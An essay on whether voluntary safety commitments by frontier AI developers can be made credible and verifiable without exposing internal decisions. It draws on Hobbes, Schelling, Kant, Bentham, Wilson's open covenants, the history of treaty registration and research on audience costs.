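# Whether verifiable commitments among AI developers require transparency of internal decisions

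## What makes a promise credible, verifiable and enforceable?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments with an interest in those systems, have promised to test them for dangerous abilities, to guard them against theft and, in some circumstances, to slow or stop their development. Outsiders see little of the evidence that would show whether these promises are kept. Training happens in closed data centres, employees write up test results in internal documents, and executives settle the hard cases in meetings. People who want the promises to be credible therefore disagree about whether outsiders need to see how an organisation makes decisions or only what it does. The disagreement is much older than AI, and most of the ideas for thinking about it come from Thomas Hobbes and Thomas Schelling.

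### Frontier developers and if-then promises

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. The term is relative, which complicates promises that use it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that the first voluntary commitments the White House secured, from seven companies in July 2023, applied to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". Readers therefore have to know where that frontier was to tell which models the commitments covered.

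Many developers have since published longer documents, called safety frameworks, that set out which tests and safeguards they will apply at each level of capability or risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

These frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gave the basic form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. His main example is a model that can advise a malicious user well enough to give that user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists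 would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. (Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.) A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

Karnofsky saw if-then commitments as a compromise. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who expect those capabilities late or never have agreed to little beyond running tests. The "if" soon became less remote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

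### Three properties that come apart

A commitment is a statement that binds its maker to a course of action by making departure impossible or damaging to the maker. A plan does not bind in this way. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the commitments of AI companies, asks the companies to distinguish plans from commitments when they explain what they would do in various situations. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it. It is verifiable if others can establish whether the maker has kept it, using evidence that the maker does not wholly control. It is enforceable if someone is able and willing to penalize a proven breach.

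A promise can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose a developer promises its investors to keep a spare copy of its best model offline. The promise is credible because losing the only copy could ruin the company, but the investors cannot check it and nobody would punish a lapse. Suppose another company, with a long record of missed deadlines, promises to publish a safety report on the day of each release. That promise is verifiable because anyone can look for the report that day, but few people expect to find it, and the company would suffer only some embarrassment if it were missing. Finally, suppose a developer signs a contract to pay heavy damages if it trains on a client's confidential files. The promise is enforceable because a court would award the damages on proof. But if the files are valuable and the training leaves no trace that the client could find, the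 client cannot verify the promise and has little reason to rely on it.

Simple arithmetic shows how the properties depend on one another. Let G be what the promisor gains from a breach, p the chance that others prove it, and L the loss that follows proof. A promisor that considers only its payoff keeps its word when p × L is greater than G. If, for example, G is $1 billion and L is $5 billion, breach pays at a 10 per cent chance of proof, where the expected loss is $500 million, but stops paying once the chance passes 20 per cent. Verification raises p and enforcement raises L. The spare copy needs neither, because G is negative and the promisor would lose by breaking its word even if nobody could prove it. The inequality leaves out conscience, error and disagreements inside the company, so anyone who thinks these matter has a reason to examine a company's deliberations as well as its incentives.

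### Hobbes on covenants

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), uses the word covenant for an agreement in which at least one side performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. In chapter 14 he imagines two parties who have both promised to perform later, with no government over them. Whoever goes first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because he has no assurance that the other will follow. Words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some coercive power, or, as Hobbes writes in chapter 17, covenants without the sword "are but words". Such a covenant is therefore void "upon any reasonable suspicion". If a common power has the right and the force to make both parties perform, the suspicion stops being reasonable and the covenant binds.

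Hobbes's argument concerns information as well as enforcement. He says the fear that voids a covenant must come from something that arose after the parties made it, "some new fact or other sign of the will not to perform", because whatever failed to stop a person from promising cannot excuse that person from performing. If I knew that you were greedy when we shook hands, your greed does not release me, but later news about your intentions might. Each party therefore has reason, from the day they agree, to watch the other for signs of its will and to think about the signs it gives off itself.

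Two developers who agree to hold back from some kind of training are in roughly this position if no law backs the agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the voluntary commitments of frontier developers in similar terms: the companies do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum, they revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, the others face pressure to follow. Under Hobbes's rule, a developer cannot back out because of secrecy that both sides accepted at the start, but it can if the other developer shuts out an inspector it used to admit.

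AI Lab Watch suggests a way to avoid the danger of going first. If a safety measure is costly and does little good unless everyone takes it, a developer can commit to take it once it has assurance that all other frontier developers will too. The site adds that the developer should explain how it could get this assurance. Getting it is the hard part, because it is what Hobbes's parties lack.

Hobbes also considers the person who breaks covenants whenever doing so benefits him. He replies in chapter 15 that someone known to reason this way can count on allies accepting him only by mistake. This argument relies on reputation, so its strength depends on how good the allies' information about that person is.

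### Schelling on making the binding visible

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) studied how people bind themselves when it benefits them. In his stock example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so does not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000. That is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim becomes true. A seller who sees the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale, but one who does not see it may hold out for $19,000, in which case the buyer has bound himself without any benefit.

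The seller in this story only needs to see the bet. Because it visibly changes the buyer's incentives, the seller doesn't have to search for signs of what the buyer privately intends, as Hobbes's parties had to do with each other. This is probably the best argument for keeping deliberations closed, because a promisor's reasoning matters much less if the promisor can visibly bind itself.

Schelling also explains how the device can fail. A party can pledge its reputation only if others know both what it pledged and what happened. (Whether leaders lose political support at home for publicly backing out, an "audience cost", is an empirical question.) The commitment must also be hard to undo for those who would want to. In the house example, the seller can pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A company that may rewrite its own safety framework at will can undo its commitment without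 paying anyone.

Discretion weakens a commitment in a similar way, because the other side can foresee the excuse. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes and the company has since revised, covered the case where a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The company would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". The second option left the company to judge which protocols were enough at the moment when it would least want to stop.

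Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be held to the loan. In his words, "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". He also notes that the parties cannot always observe whether a promise has been kept. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot see how the voter voted, and may have to pay only if the candidate wins. The bargain then depends on something both sides can observe, even though neither cares about it for its own sake. Promises about AI have the same difficulty, because people worry about dangerous capabilities but can only write promises about things like test scores or amounts of computing power.

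### Transparency of what, to whom and when

Transparency can mean disclosing at least three different things. A promisor can disclose the promise itself, the kind of transparency that Woodrow Wilson's call for open covenants made famous. It can disclose its conduct, meaning what it trained, tested, secured or released. Or it can disclose its deliberation, meaning the information, reasons and disagreements behind an internal decision.

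It also matters who can see the information. Public disclosure makes it available to everyone, including rivals. A regulator may be able to demand documents that nobody else sees. Under delegated inspection, an outsider gets confidential access and reports only conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes delegated inspection for AI, modeled on industries where independent auditors already review sensitive material and publish findings that others can rely on.

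The timing of disclosure also matters. An outsider who learns of a decision beforehand can object to it, one who learns of it while the company is carrying it out can perhaps interrupt it, and one who learns afterwards can only punish or draw lessons. Board minutes that historians read after thirty years and power readings that an inspector receives the same day are both forms of transparency, but an objection to one may not apply to the other.

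### A promise about T and S

Suppose a developer promises not to train any model past capability level T until safeguards S are in place. It could break this promise in at least four ways.

| Way of breaking the promise | What an outsider must know to detect it | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden training run | All the large stocks of chips that the developer owns or rents, and what they were running | Conduct |
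| A weak test for T | What the testers asked of the model, how hard they tried to draw the ability out, and what a better test finds | Conduct, if the outsider can test the model; the reason for the weakness only in deliberation |
| A quiet redefinition of T | The wording on the day of the promise, the wording now, and how staff apply it | Conduct if the text changes; only deliberation if staff merely read it differently |
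| An exception granted by the chief executive | That the model had reached T, that S was missing, that training went on, and who allowed it on what grounds | Conduct for the continued training; only deliberation for the exception and its grounds |

A hidden training run is the simplest case in principle, because it needs chips, electricity and staff, which inspectors can find without reading internal memos. However, inspectors can confirm that every declared machine behaved as promised and still not know whether there are undeclared ones.

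Tests are harder to rely on, because they are the only way to observe T. Karnofsky warns that a model which seems to lack an ability may display it under different prompts, after further training or with better tools, so a tester who makes little effort will underestimate what it can do. He also notes that the most common tests in 2024 were strictly easier than the tasks they stood in for, such as answering questions about biology instead of helping with an actual weapon. A model that fails the easy test probably cannot do the hard task, but passing does not show that it can. A developer that wants to keep training can therefore test lazily and report that the model failed, or accept a pass and argue that it proves little. An outsider with access to the model can run a better test and settle what the model can do, but test scores cannot establish whether the company's own testers were hurried,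 mistaken or under orders.

There is now some evidence on how often developers redefine their commitments quietly. Zhu traced individual commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks and checked whether each material change appeared in the developer's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with such an account, Zhu found 392 material changes, 30 per cent of which the accounts omitted entirely. The figure rises to 64 per cent if it includes changes where the account named the commitment, or its general class, without saying how it had changed. On this broader count, 70 per cent of weakened commitments went undisclosed, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones.

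One of the changes was to a threshold of the kind T stands for. Google DeepMind had defined a level of AI research ability as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It then removed the 2x figure, changing the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

These figures come from a single author's preprint. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. The coders disagreed mainly about where full disclosure ends and partial disclosure begins, so the 30 per cent figure is safer. Zhu also draws no conclusion about motive. But Zhu used only public documents, so a patient outside reader who has kept the old version can detect a redefinition, though not a change in how staff interpret "substantially". Keeping the old version matters because Zhu found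 nine files that developers had replaced with changed text under the same address or version label.

The chief executive's exception is the case that depends most on internal decisions. Suppose the test shows T, safeguards S need another two months, and the chief executive lets the training run continue because a competitor is about to release. An inspector could detect the breach without reading any emails by comparing the test result, the state of the safeguards and the training log, but with the log alone would see only an ordinary run. If the framework allows exceptions in an emergency, even all three records can't settle whether there was a breach, because whether this was an emergency depends on what the chief executive knew and why they let the run continue.

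An agreement could require the developer to report whenever it invokes an exception. Hobbes thought that a covenant to accuse oneself is invalid without assurance of pardon, and a duty to confess without any leniency is close to such a covenant. Alternatively, the developer could make a promise with no exceptions. A breach would then be visible in its conduct, but the developer would give up flexibility that it may one day have good reason to want.

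## What did the case for open treaties ask to be made public?

Hobbes's covenants have two parties, and both know the terms. A treaty between governments also commits people who took no part in making it and may never have read it, such as the taxpayers who will fund it and the allies who must enforce it. From the 1780s to the founding of the United Nations, philosophers and diplomats argued about how much of a treaty and its negotiation these people should see.

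### Kant on hidden reservations and unspeakable rules

Immanuel Kant wrote *Perpetual Peace* (1795) in the form of a treaty. Under its first preliminary article, no peace treaty is valid if a party has tacitly reserved grounds for a future war. Kant had in mind a ruler who is too exhausted to keep fighting and signs without mentioning an old claim that he intends to revive at a better moment. Kant calls such a treaty a mere truce. In his view, a real peace ends every existing cause of war, including claims unknown to both sides that someone might later find in old documents.

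Nobody can find a mental reservation by reading the treaty. Kant's remedy is that whatever claim the ruler kept back no longer counts as a ground for war. This remedy is simple and does not require access to the ruler's private counsels. Reformers tried it again in 1918 and 1919, but it depends on somebody being able to reject the old claim when the ruler revives it.

In an appendix, Kant gives a more general test. He holds that actions affecting other people's rights are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicity", where a maxim is the rule on which a person acts. To apply the test, one imagines announcing the rule. The rule is unjust if announcing it would defeat its purpose or inevitably turn everyone against it.

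Kant considers a state that has promised another state aid or territory and then finds that its survival depends on getting out of the promise. He asks whether its ruler may say that he gave his word as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, and now withdraws it as the state's highest official, who has to answer to the state. Kant replies that other states would avoid an alliance with any ruler who announced this rule in advance, so the rule fails. The chief executive's exception for a competitor's release would fail in the same way if the developer kept it private. If the developer published it in the safety commitment, it would probably pass, and readers could decide how much the commitment was still worth.

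The test also rules out attacking a neighbour merely because it has grown strong, since the neighbour would strike first if it knew of the plan. But Kant points out that passing the test does not show that a rule is just, because a ruler with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans.

Kant's test is a thought experiment about rules and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. A police force can announce that it uses unmarked cars without saying where they are tonight. A government could likewise publicly defend the rule that its envoys negotiate in private, and the test would then permit the private talks. Kant even allows his imaginary treaty one secret article, partly as a joke. Under this article, governments armed for war should consult the philosophers but may keep quiet about it, because rulers would find it humiliating to seek advice from their subjects.

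### Bentham on knowing in time

In *The Principles of International Law*, Jeremy Bentham argued that the cabinet should keep no negotiation secret from the public, at any stage. For readers who rejected this, he offered the narrower proposal that the cabinet should never keep a concluded treaty secret, and later reformers mostly took up that one. Both proposals come from a paper about an exchange in the House of Lords on 22 May 1789, when Lord Stormont asked about secret articles and the foreign minister refused to answer. Bentham blamed the rules that allowed the refusal. He wrote this and the related papers in the late 1780s, and an editor assembled them into a peace plan after his death.

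Bentham's main argument was that Parliament learned of secret dealings too late to control them: "Over measures of which you have no knowledge, you can apply no controul." Ministers could not tax the nation or maintain troops against its will, yet a minister whose secret dealings led to war did both. Parliament could in theory refuse money for the war or punish the minister afterwards, but Bentham thought these remedies together were "not worth a straw". Once a war had begun, Parliament could not end it alone, and it would not refuse money for defence while the enemy threatened the country. Ministers held office because they had a majority, so they had little punishment to fear. Bentham knew of ministers whom Parliament had punished for making peace, but of none whom it had even questioned for starting a war. He argued that a corrupt minister might waste £30,000 or £40,000 on pensions for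 his friends, while a war cost fifty or a hundred million, so the foreign department most needed checks yet was the only one without any.

Bentham thought foreign governments would still negotiate with a government that published everything. He expected the same people to turn up as before and to put more in writing. He challenged his opponents to find any case, real or possible, in which a lack of secrecy did substantial harm, and in a footnote he put the burden of proof on them.

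Some of what he concedes makes the first proposition harder to accept. He relies heavily on Britain's strength, arguing that a country stronger than any two others doesn't need surprise. He believed that publicity would benefit weak states too, but he argues for this much less. He also describes a British public more eager for war than its ministers, and newspapers that always presented Britain as in the right. He says Walpole and Newcastle were both forced into war. If the public behaves that way, negotiating in public could wreck a compromise that ministers would otherwise have reached. Publishing a finished treaty carries less of this risk, because the public then judges the whole bargain instead of each concession as a minister makes it.

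### The secret treaties of the First World War

In the Treaty of London of April 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly promised Italy the Austrian Tyrol, territory at the head of the Adriatic and parts of the Dalmatian coast if it joined the war on their side. Italy's government agreed to do so within a month, while most of its parliament favoured neutrality and had not seen the treaty. In the Sykes-Picot agreement of 1916, Britain and France, with Russia's consent, divided much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab territory into zones for themselves.

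Russia's foreign ministry held copies of secret treaties, which the Bolsheviks found when they seized power in November 1917. In *Publication of the Secret Treaties*, which announced their release, Trotsky (1917) called secret diplomacy a weapon that a propertied minority uses to deceive the majority. He added that the treaties no longer bound Russia's workers, soldiers and peasants. His government therefore had no further use for the secrets, and publishing them harmed governments it hoped to see overthrown.

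The Allied governments had told their publics that they were fighting for the rights of small nations, but the documents showed that they had been bargaining over other people's land. The Manchester Guardian published the treaties on 12 December 1917. According to *Lenin and Trotsky on Wikileaks (well, sort of)*, a piece in the socialist journal Links, this caused an uproar in Britain and the United States. openDemocracy judges that the documents had their greatest impact in the United States. Nobody polled opinion in 1917, so it is hard to say how much trust the Allies lost. But the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, restated his country's war aims on 5 January 1918, and President Woodrow Wilson presented his Fourteen Points to Congress three days later.

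Wilson's government already knew about some of the treaties. The podcast episode *The Fourteen Points* (The History of the Twentieth Century, 2019) recounts that after the United States entered the war, Wilson's administration asked the Allies about the rumoured agreements, and the British supplied copies of the Treaty of London, Sykes-Picot and a treaty with Romania. The Americans did not ask about Germany's colonial holdings in Africa, China and the Pacific, and the British did not volunteer anything about them. Yet early in 1917 the Allies had promised to support Japan's claim to Germany's rights in the Chinese province of Shantung, which caused Wilson great trouble two years later. The documents the British supplied were genuine, but the Americans could not tell from them what was missing. This is an early example of the completeness problem, the difficulty of showing that a declaration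 is complete.

### What Wilson meant by "openly arrived at"

In the first of his Fourteen Points, Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". After these, there were to be no private international understandings of any kind, and diplomacy was to proceed "always frankly and in the public view". If we take his words literally, Wilson was asking for both things Bentham had asked for, published treaties and open negotiations.

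Wilson soon said he had meant only that governments should make completed treaties public, and that they should still negotiate without undue publicity. *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a short June cable in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, reported that he had explained this in a letter and that the Senate had rejected a proposal for public discussion of treaties.

In October 1918 Frank Cobb, a newspaper editor, and Walter Lippmann, who had worked on Wilson's peace programme, wrote a commentary on the Fourteen Points for the president's approval. *Interpretation of the 14 Points Plan* (Cobb and Lippmann, 1918) turned the clarification into a rule that nothing that happens in confidential negotiations is binding unless it appears in the final, published covenant. Like Kant, they denied hidden understandings any force, so nobody would need to sit in on the talks.

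Bentham wanted treaties published so that taxpayers could stop a bad agreement. Cobb and Lippmann wanted them published because they expected every nation to take on some obligation to enforce every treaty, and they argued that nations cannot assume obligations "in matters of which they are ignorant". To enforce a treaty, a nation needs to know its terms but does not need the minutes of the negotiations.

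### Closed doors at Paris

The peace conference of 1919 was even more closed than the clarification had suggested. A Council of Ten, with leaders and ministers from five powers, directed it at first. From late March, Wilson, Lloyd George, Georges Clemenceau of France and Vittorio Orlando of Italy made the main decisions as the Council of Four. In *Secret Diplomacy*, Reinsch (1922) quotes the official defence that discussing differences in the press would "inflame public opinion" and make compromise impossible. Delegates of the smaller Allied states got only a summary of the treaty, one day before the Germans received the full text.

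That last detail comes from Robert Lansing, Wilson's Secretary of State, who wrote *The Peace Negotiations* (1921) after falling out with the president. His account is hostile, and Wilson had kept him out of many of the meetings he complains about. Lansing argues that secrecy breeds suspicion, which makes people less frank and so leads to more secrecy. He thought the public and most delegates lost confidence in Wilson's devotion to open diplomacy.

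One of Lansing's two main examples is Fiume, an Adriatic port that Italy demanded although the Treaty of London had not promised it. In private meetings, some Americans encouraged the Italians to believe that Wilson would give way. The Italian leaders then campaigned for Fiume at home and could not back down when they learned the truth. On 23 April Wilson appealed directly to the Italian people, and Orlando left Paris the next day. Lansing was certain that there would have been no Fiume affair without the secrecy, but his own account only partly supports this. The private assurances did mislead the Italians, but the public campaign made compromise nearly impossible, much as the defenders of closed sessions had predicted.

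His other example is harder to excuse. Japan threatened not to sign the treaty unless it received Germany's rights in Shantung, and the Council agreed. In return, Japan's delegates dropped a proposed amendment on racial equality and promised orally to restore certain sovereign rights to China. According to Lansing, no written confirmation or formal public declaration followed. A private promise alongside the published treaty was exactly what Wilson's clarified rule was meant to rule out. (Japan did agree to hand the territory back, in a published treaty of 1922.)

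### Registration under the League and the United Nations

The Covenant of the League of Nations included the narrower version of Wilson's first point. Article 18 required members to register every new treaty with the League's Secretariat, which would publish it, and provided that no such treaty "shall be binding until so registered".

This penalty was severe and could fall on the wrong party. A state that regretted a treaty might claim it was not bound because nobody had registered it. The other side could register the treaty, but until then its rights were in doubt. Lawyers disagreed about whether an unregistered treaty was void or only unenforceable until it was registered, and the League never settled the question. The League also could not compel its members to comply. As early as 1922 Reinsch complained that some of the strongest powers were ignoring the rule, while Soviet Russia, which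 was not a member, willingly sent in its treaties.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 set a milder sanction. Under Article 102, members must still register their treaties, but an unregistered treaty remains binding. The parties cannot invoke it before any organ of the United Nations, including the International Court of Justice. The Court confirmed this reading in 1994, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over minutes that their foreign ministers had signed in 1990. Qatar had registered the minutes six months after the signing, and Bahrain denied that they were a treaty. The Court held that they were an international agreement, and that registering an agreement late, or never, does not make it less binding. The weaker rule therefore protects a state that relied on an unregistered promise, but it also allows secret promises to remain binding.

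The registration system works well as a public record, with tens of thousands of treaties that anyone can look up. It has been much less useful against governments determined to hide something. In August 1939 the Soviet Union, then a League member, and Germany, which had left, signed a secret protocol dividing eastern Europe between them. Read literally, Article 18 meant the protocol was not binding, but the two states partitioned Poland within weeks, and Soviet officials denied until 1989 that the protocol existed. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed at Sèvres to attack Egypt and did so within days. The penalty for keeping the agreement secret was losing the right to sue on it, which was unlikely to deter them.

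In both cases, each party wanted to go ahead and did not need a court. Denying legal force to a secret agreement deters only parties that might need someone else to enforce it. The register also does not solve the completeness problem, because the Secretariat files what governments send and does not search for what they withhold. Secret treaties seem to have become rarer since 1945, but nobody can count the ones that have stayed secret.

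### Open policy and confidential negotiation

Harold Nicolson, a British diplomat who served at the Paris conference, gave the best-known statement of the compromise in *Diplomacy* (1939). He thought people used "diplomacy" to mean two different activities. One is foreign policy, which in a democracy the cabinet should settle with the approval of the people's representatives and never keep secret. The other is negotiation, which experienced professionals should conduct in confidence. By this standard, the Four did nothing wrong by negotiating the Treaty of Versailles in secret, since the treaty itself was public.

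It is hard to say whether Wilson's refusal to give Italy the port of Fiume was a policy or a negotiating position. In late March Lansing noted that the president should tell the Italians plainly that he would never consent, and Wilson continued the private talks for more than three weeks before announcing his refusal. If the refusal was a policy, Nicolson's rule required him to declare it. But negotiators routinely keep quiet about what they will refuse to concede, and nearly any aim can be described as a negotiating position while the talks last.

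Reinsch, an American political scientist and former envoy to China, made a similar distinction but was more suspicious of secrecy. He accepted that even a leader like Lincoln needed some confidential communications, and thought secrecy of method less serious than secrecy about aims and agreements. However, he doubted the popular comparison with company directors, who also do not do their business in public. Shareholders, he wrote, would be reluctant to let a board settle matters of life and death "in secret conclave".

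### The Senate and the Treaty of Versailles

Another danger of confidential negotiation is that leaders may promise things their publics will not honour. Reinsch thought that the negotiators at Paris had cut themselves off from the people who would have to back them. The US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles seems to be proof of this. The treaty contained the League Covenant, Wilson's own project, and other governments had negotiated expecting the United States to join. The Senate voted the treaty down in November 1919 and again in March 1920, when it fell seven votes short of the necessary two-thirds.

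Yet secrecy explains little of this defeat, because the senators knew what the Covenant said and disliked it. The negotiators published a draft on 14 February 1919. Early in March more than a third of the senators, enough to block a treaty, publicly declared that they could not accept it in that form. Every government in Paris had this warning almost four months before the signing. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, later offered to approve the treaty with reservations, one of which would have stopped the League from committing the country to war without Congress. Wilson told the Democrats to refuse, and no version passed.

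Two bargains that leaders made in private support the charge better. The first produced the Shantung clauses, and one of Lodge's reservations withheld American assent from them. In the second, in March 1919, Wilson and Lloyd George offered France a guarantee against German attack, and in return Clemenceau gave up his demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany. The guarantee was a published treaty, but the Senate never voted on it, and Britain's half, which depended on America's, lapsed as well. France had made a real concession for a promise that Wilson could not keep without the Senate's approval. Clemenceau knew this, but he needed a better idea of whether the Senate would approve. An early public debate in Washington might have given him one, but a transcript of his own talks with Wilson would not have.

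The senators read the treaty and stopped it before it bound the country, as Bentham had wanted a legislature to be able to do. Italy's deputies had no chance in 1915 to judge the treaty that committed them to war.

Nearly all these writers would therefore have governments publish their treaties, for independent reasons. Taxpayers need the text to be able to refuse, and enforcers need it to be able to act. Nicolson would also have governments publish the policy behind a treaty. Only Bentham asks for the negotiations to be public, and this is the weakest part of his argument. A developer that publishes its safety framework has done most of what Wilson's clarified rule would require, provided it has no private understanding with anyone about when the framework applies.

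Publishing a covenant does not show whether anyone is keeping it, and the case for open treaties includes much less about how to check compliance. Wilson's fourth point called for "adequate guarantees" that nations would reduce their armaments. Cobb and Lippmann admitted that nobody had yet determined what those guarantees should be or how to judge them, and they left the details to a future commission.

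## Does public accountability make promises more credible?

Bentham wanted Parliament to know about treaties in time to stop the bad ones. Since the 1990s, political scientists have asked whether this kind of control also makes a government's promises to other countries more credible. A government that answers to voters, rivals and judges at home may find it harder to break its word, and foreigners who understand this may believe it more readily. Versions of this idea differ in how much of a government's decision-making the people at home have to see.

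### A bet with the voters

The best-known version concerns audience costs, the domestic penalty a leader suffers for publicly making a threat or promise and then backing out. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition between two states. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses whatever the dispute was about and also incurs audience costs, which grow the longer the public confrontation lasts. Audience costs work like the buyer's bet in Schelling's house example, except that voters impose the loss and it increases over time.

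In *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, Özyurt (2014) works through a simple case in which each side knows everything about the other. Suppose war would cost either leader 10, and audience costs grow by 2 a week for leader A and by 1 a week for leader B. After five weeks, backing down would cost A as much as war, so from then on A would rather fight. B reaches that point after ten weeks. B can see that A will be locked in first and that waiting gains nothing, so B concedes on the first day. A wins because its audience costs would grow faster, even though its audience never has to impose them.

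In Fearon's model, leaders know what war would cost them but can only guess what it would cost the other side. A leader who dreads war is reluctant to let audience costs mount, so one who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, relative audience costs affect who backs down, but visible military strength and interests have no direct effect because both sides took them into account beforehand. He expected democracies, with their stronger audiences, to back down less often and to signal their intentions more clearly.

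A harsher audience can also put a leader at a disadvantage. Özyurt kept Fearon's game but added a chance that either leader is simply stubborn and will never back down, which gives flexible leaders a reason to imitate stubborn ones. The leader with the harsher audience loses more with each extra week, and so will wait only if the opponent is fairly likely to give in soon. In equilibrium, the opponent with the milder audience therefore gives in at a faster rate, and if he still holds out, he looks stubborn sooner than the other leader does. Özyurt shows that this disadvantage can outweigh the benefit of being locked in first when the prize is small compared with the losses from war, or when each side already thought the other was probably stubborn.

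### What voters punish

These models assume that voters punish empty threats. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) tested this assumption with survey experiments. In the main one, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he had threatened to push the invaders back and then sent no troops. The invader won in both versions. About 49 per cent of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with 33 per cent of the other group. The penalty appeared in a wide range of circumstances and grew with the level of escalation.

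However, Tomz's president who backs down differs from the one who stays out in two ways. He broke his word, but he also threatened war, which some voters dislike whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two reactions by adding a president who threatens force and then uses it. Comparing him with the president who backs down gives the penalty for inconsistency, and comparing him with the one who stays out gives the penalty for belligerence. Their results suggest that earlier experiments overstated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two penalties depends heavily on who a leader's supporters are. A leader with dovish supporters may lose most of their approval by making the threat.

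Voters may also be judging a leader's competence rather than consistency. A researcher who worked on a later experiment reports in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) that domestic audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation. A competent leader sometimes ought to change course. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) describes an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs "shrink dramatically" if the president can point to new information that made backing down prudent.

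Anyone who follows the news can notice that a president threatened force and then did nothing. But if the president says that new information justified the change, voters would need to know roughly what the president knew to judge whether the information was real and whether it justified backing down. The excuse is sometimes true. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. However, a president who had lost his nerve could give a similar explanation.

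Even a real penalty for backing down may be too small to make a threat credible, since it has to exceed the political cost of fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the two. They ran experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

Nearly all this work concerns threats, and promises to cooperate may be different. Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) describes a trade experiment in which some respondents learned that a proposed restriction would break an international agreement. This mattered mainly to respondents without strong views on trade, while the rest largely judged the policy itself.

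### Leaders who backed down

Researchers tell survey respondents plainly that the president went back on a threat. In a real crisis, the public also hears a great deal of other news and the government's explanations. Snyder and Borghard therefore searched crises since 1945 for a case in which the public had opposed a threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out. They found no clear case.

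Their best test is the Suez crisis. On 30 October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, and the two countries bombed its airfields and landed a small force. They stopped a week after the ultimatum under American financial pressure. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, had publicly backed down from a clear threat, so he should have lost a lot of public support. Yet a few days after the ceasefire 53 per cent of the British public approved of his handling of the crisis, although more people had thought the attack wrong than right when it began. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics attacked him for using force at all and for lying to Parliament about his collusion with Israel,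 but hardly anyone complained that he had failed to carry out his ultimatum.

President Jimmy Carter suffered politically after failing to free the American hostages in Iran, but the timing is evidence against audience costs as the cause. By January 1980, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have taken stronger action, and he did not threaten military action to free the hostages until April. Voters seem to have punished a policy they considered weak, and probably would have done so even if he had never made the threat.

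Leaders also avoid making threats that would limit their choices later. Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader to something he was not already resolved to do. Warnings of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than explicit military threats. Google DeepMind's old option to "implement additional protocols" similarly let the company decide later what to do.

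The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), after studying about a dozen great-power crises that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders prefer to keep their options open, that opponents take little notice when leaders do commit themselves, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. The political scientist Slantchev defended the theory in a reply, arguing that it does not specify which kinds of government can generate audience costs. If he is right, the claim about democracies is an extra assumption, and disproving it would not disprove the theory's mechanism.

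Defenders of the theory also have an explanation for the missing cases. If audience costs are high, sensible leaders will not make threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see leaders punished for backing down. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes abandon threats and that we can study what happens to them. Both points seem right, but the defenders' argument makes the theory hard to test. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to address this by fitting a model of strategic behaviour to the record of disputes and estimating audience costs for 125 countries. They found that a free press and the rules for removing the executive both matter, though this finding depends on how good their model is.

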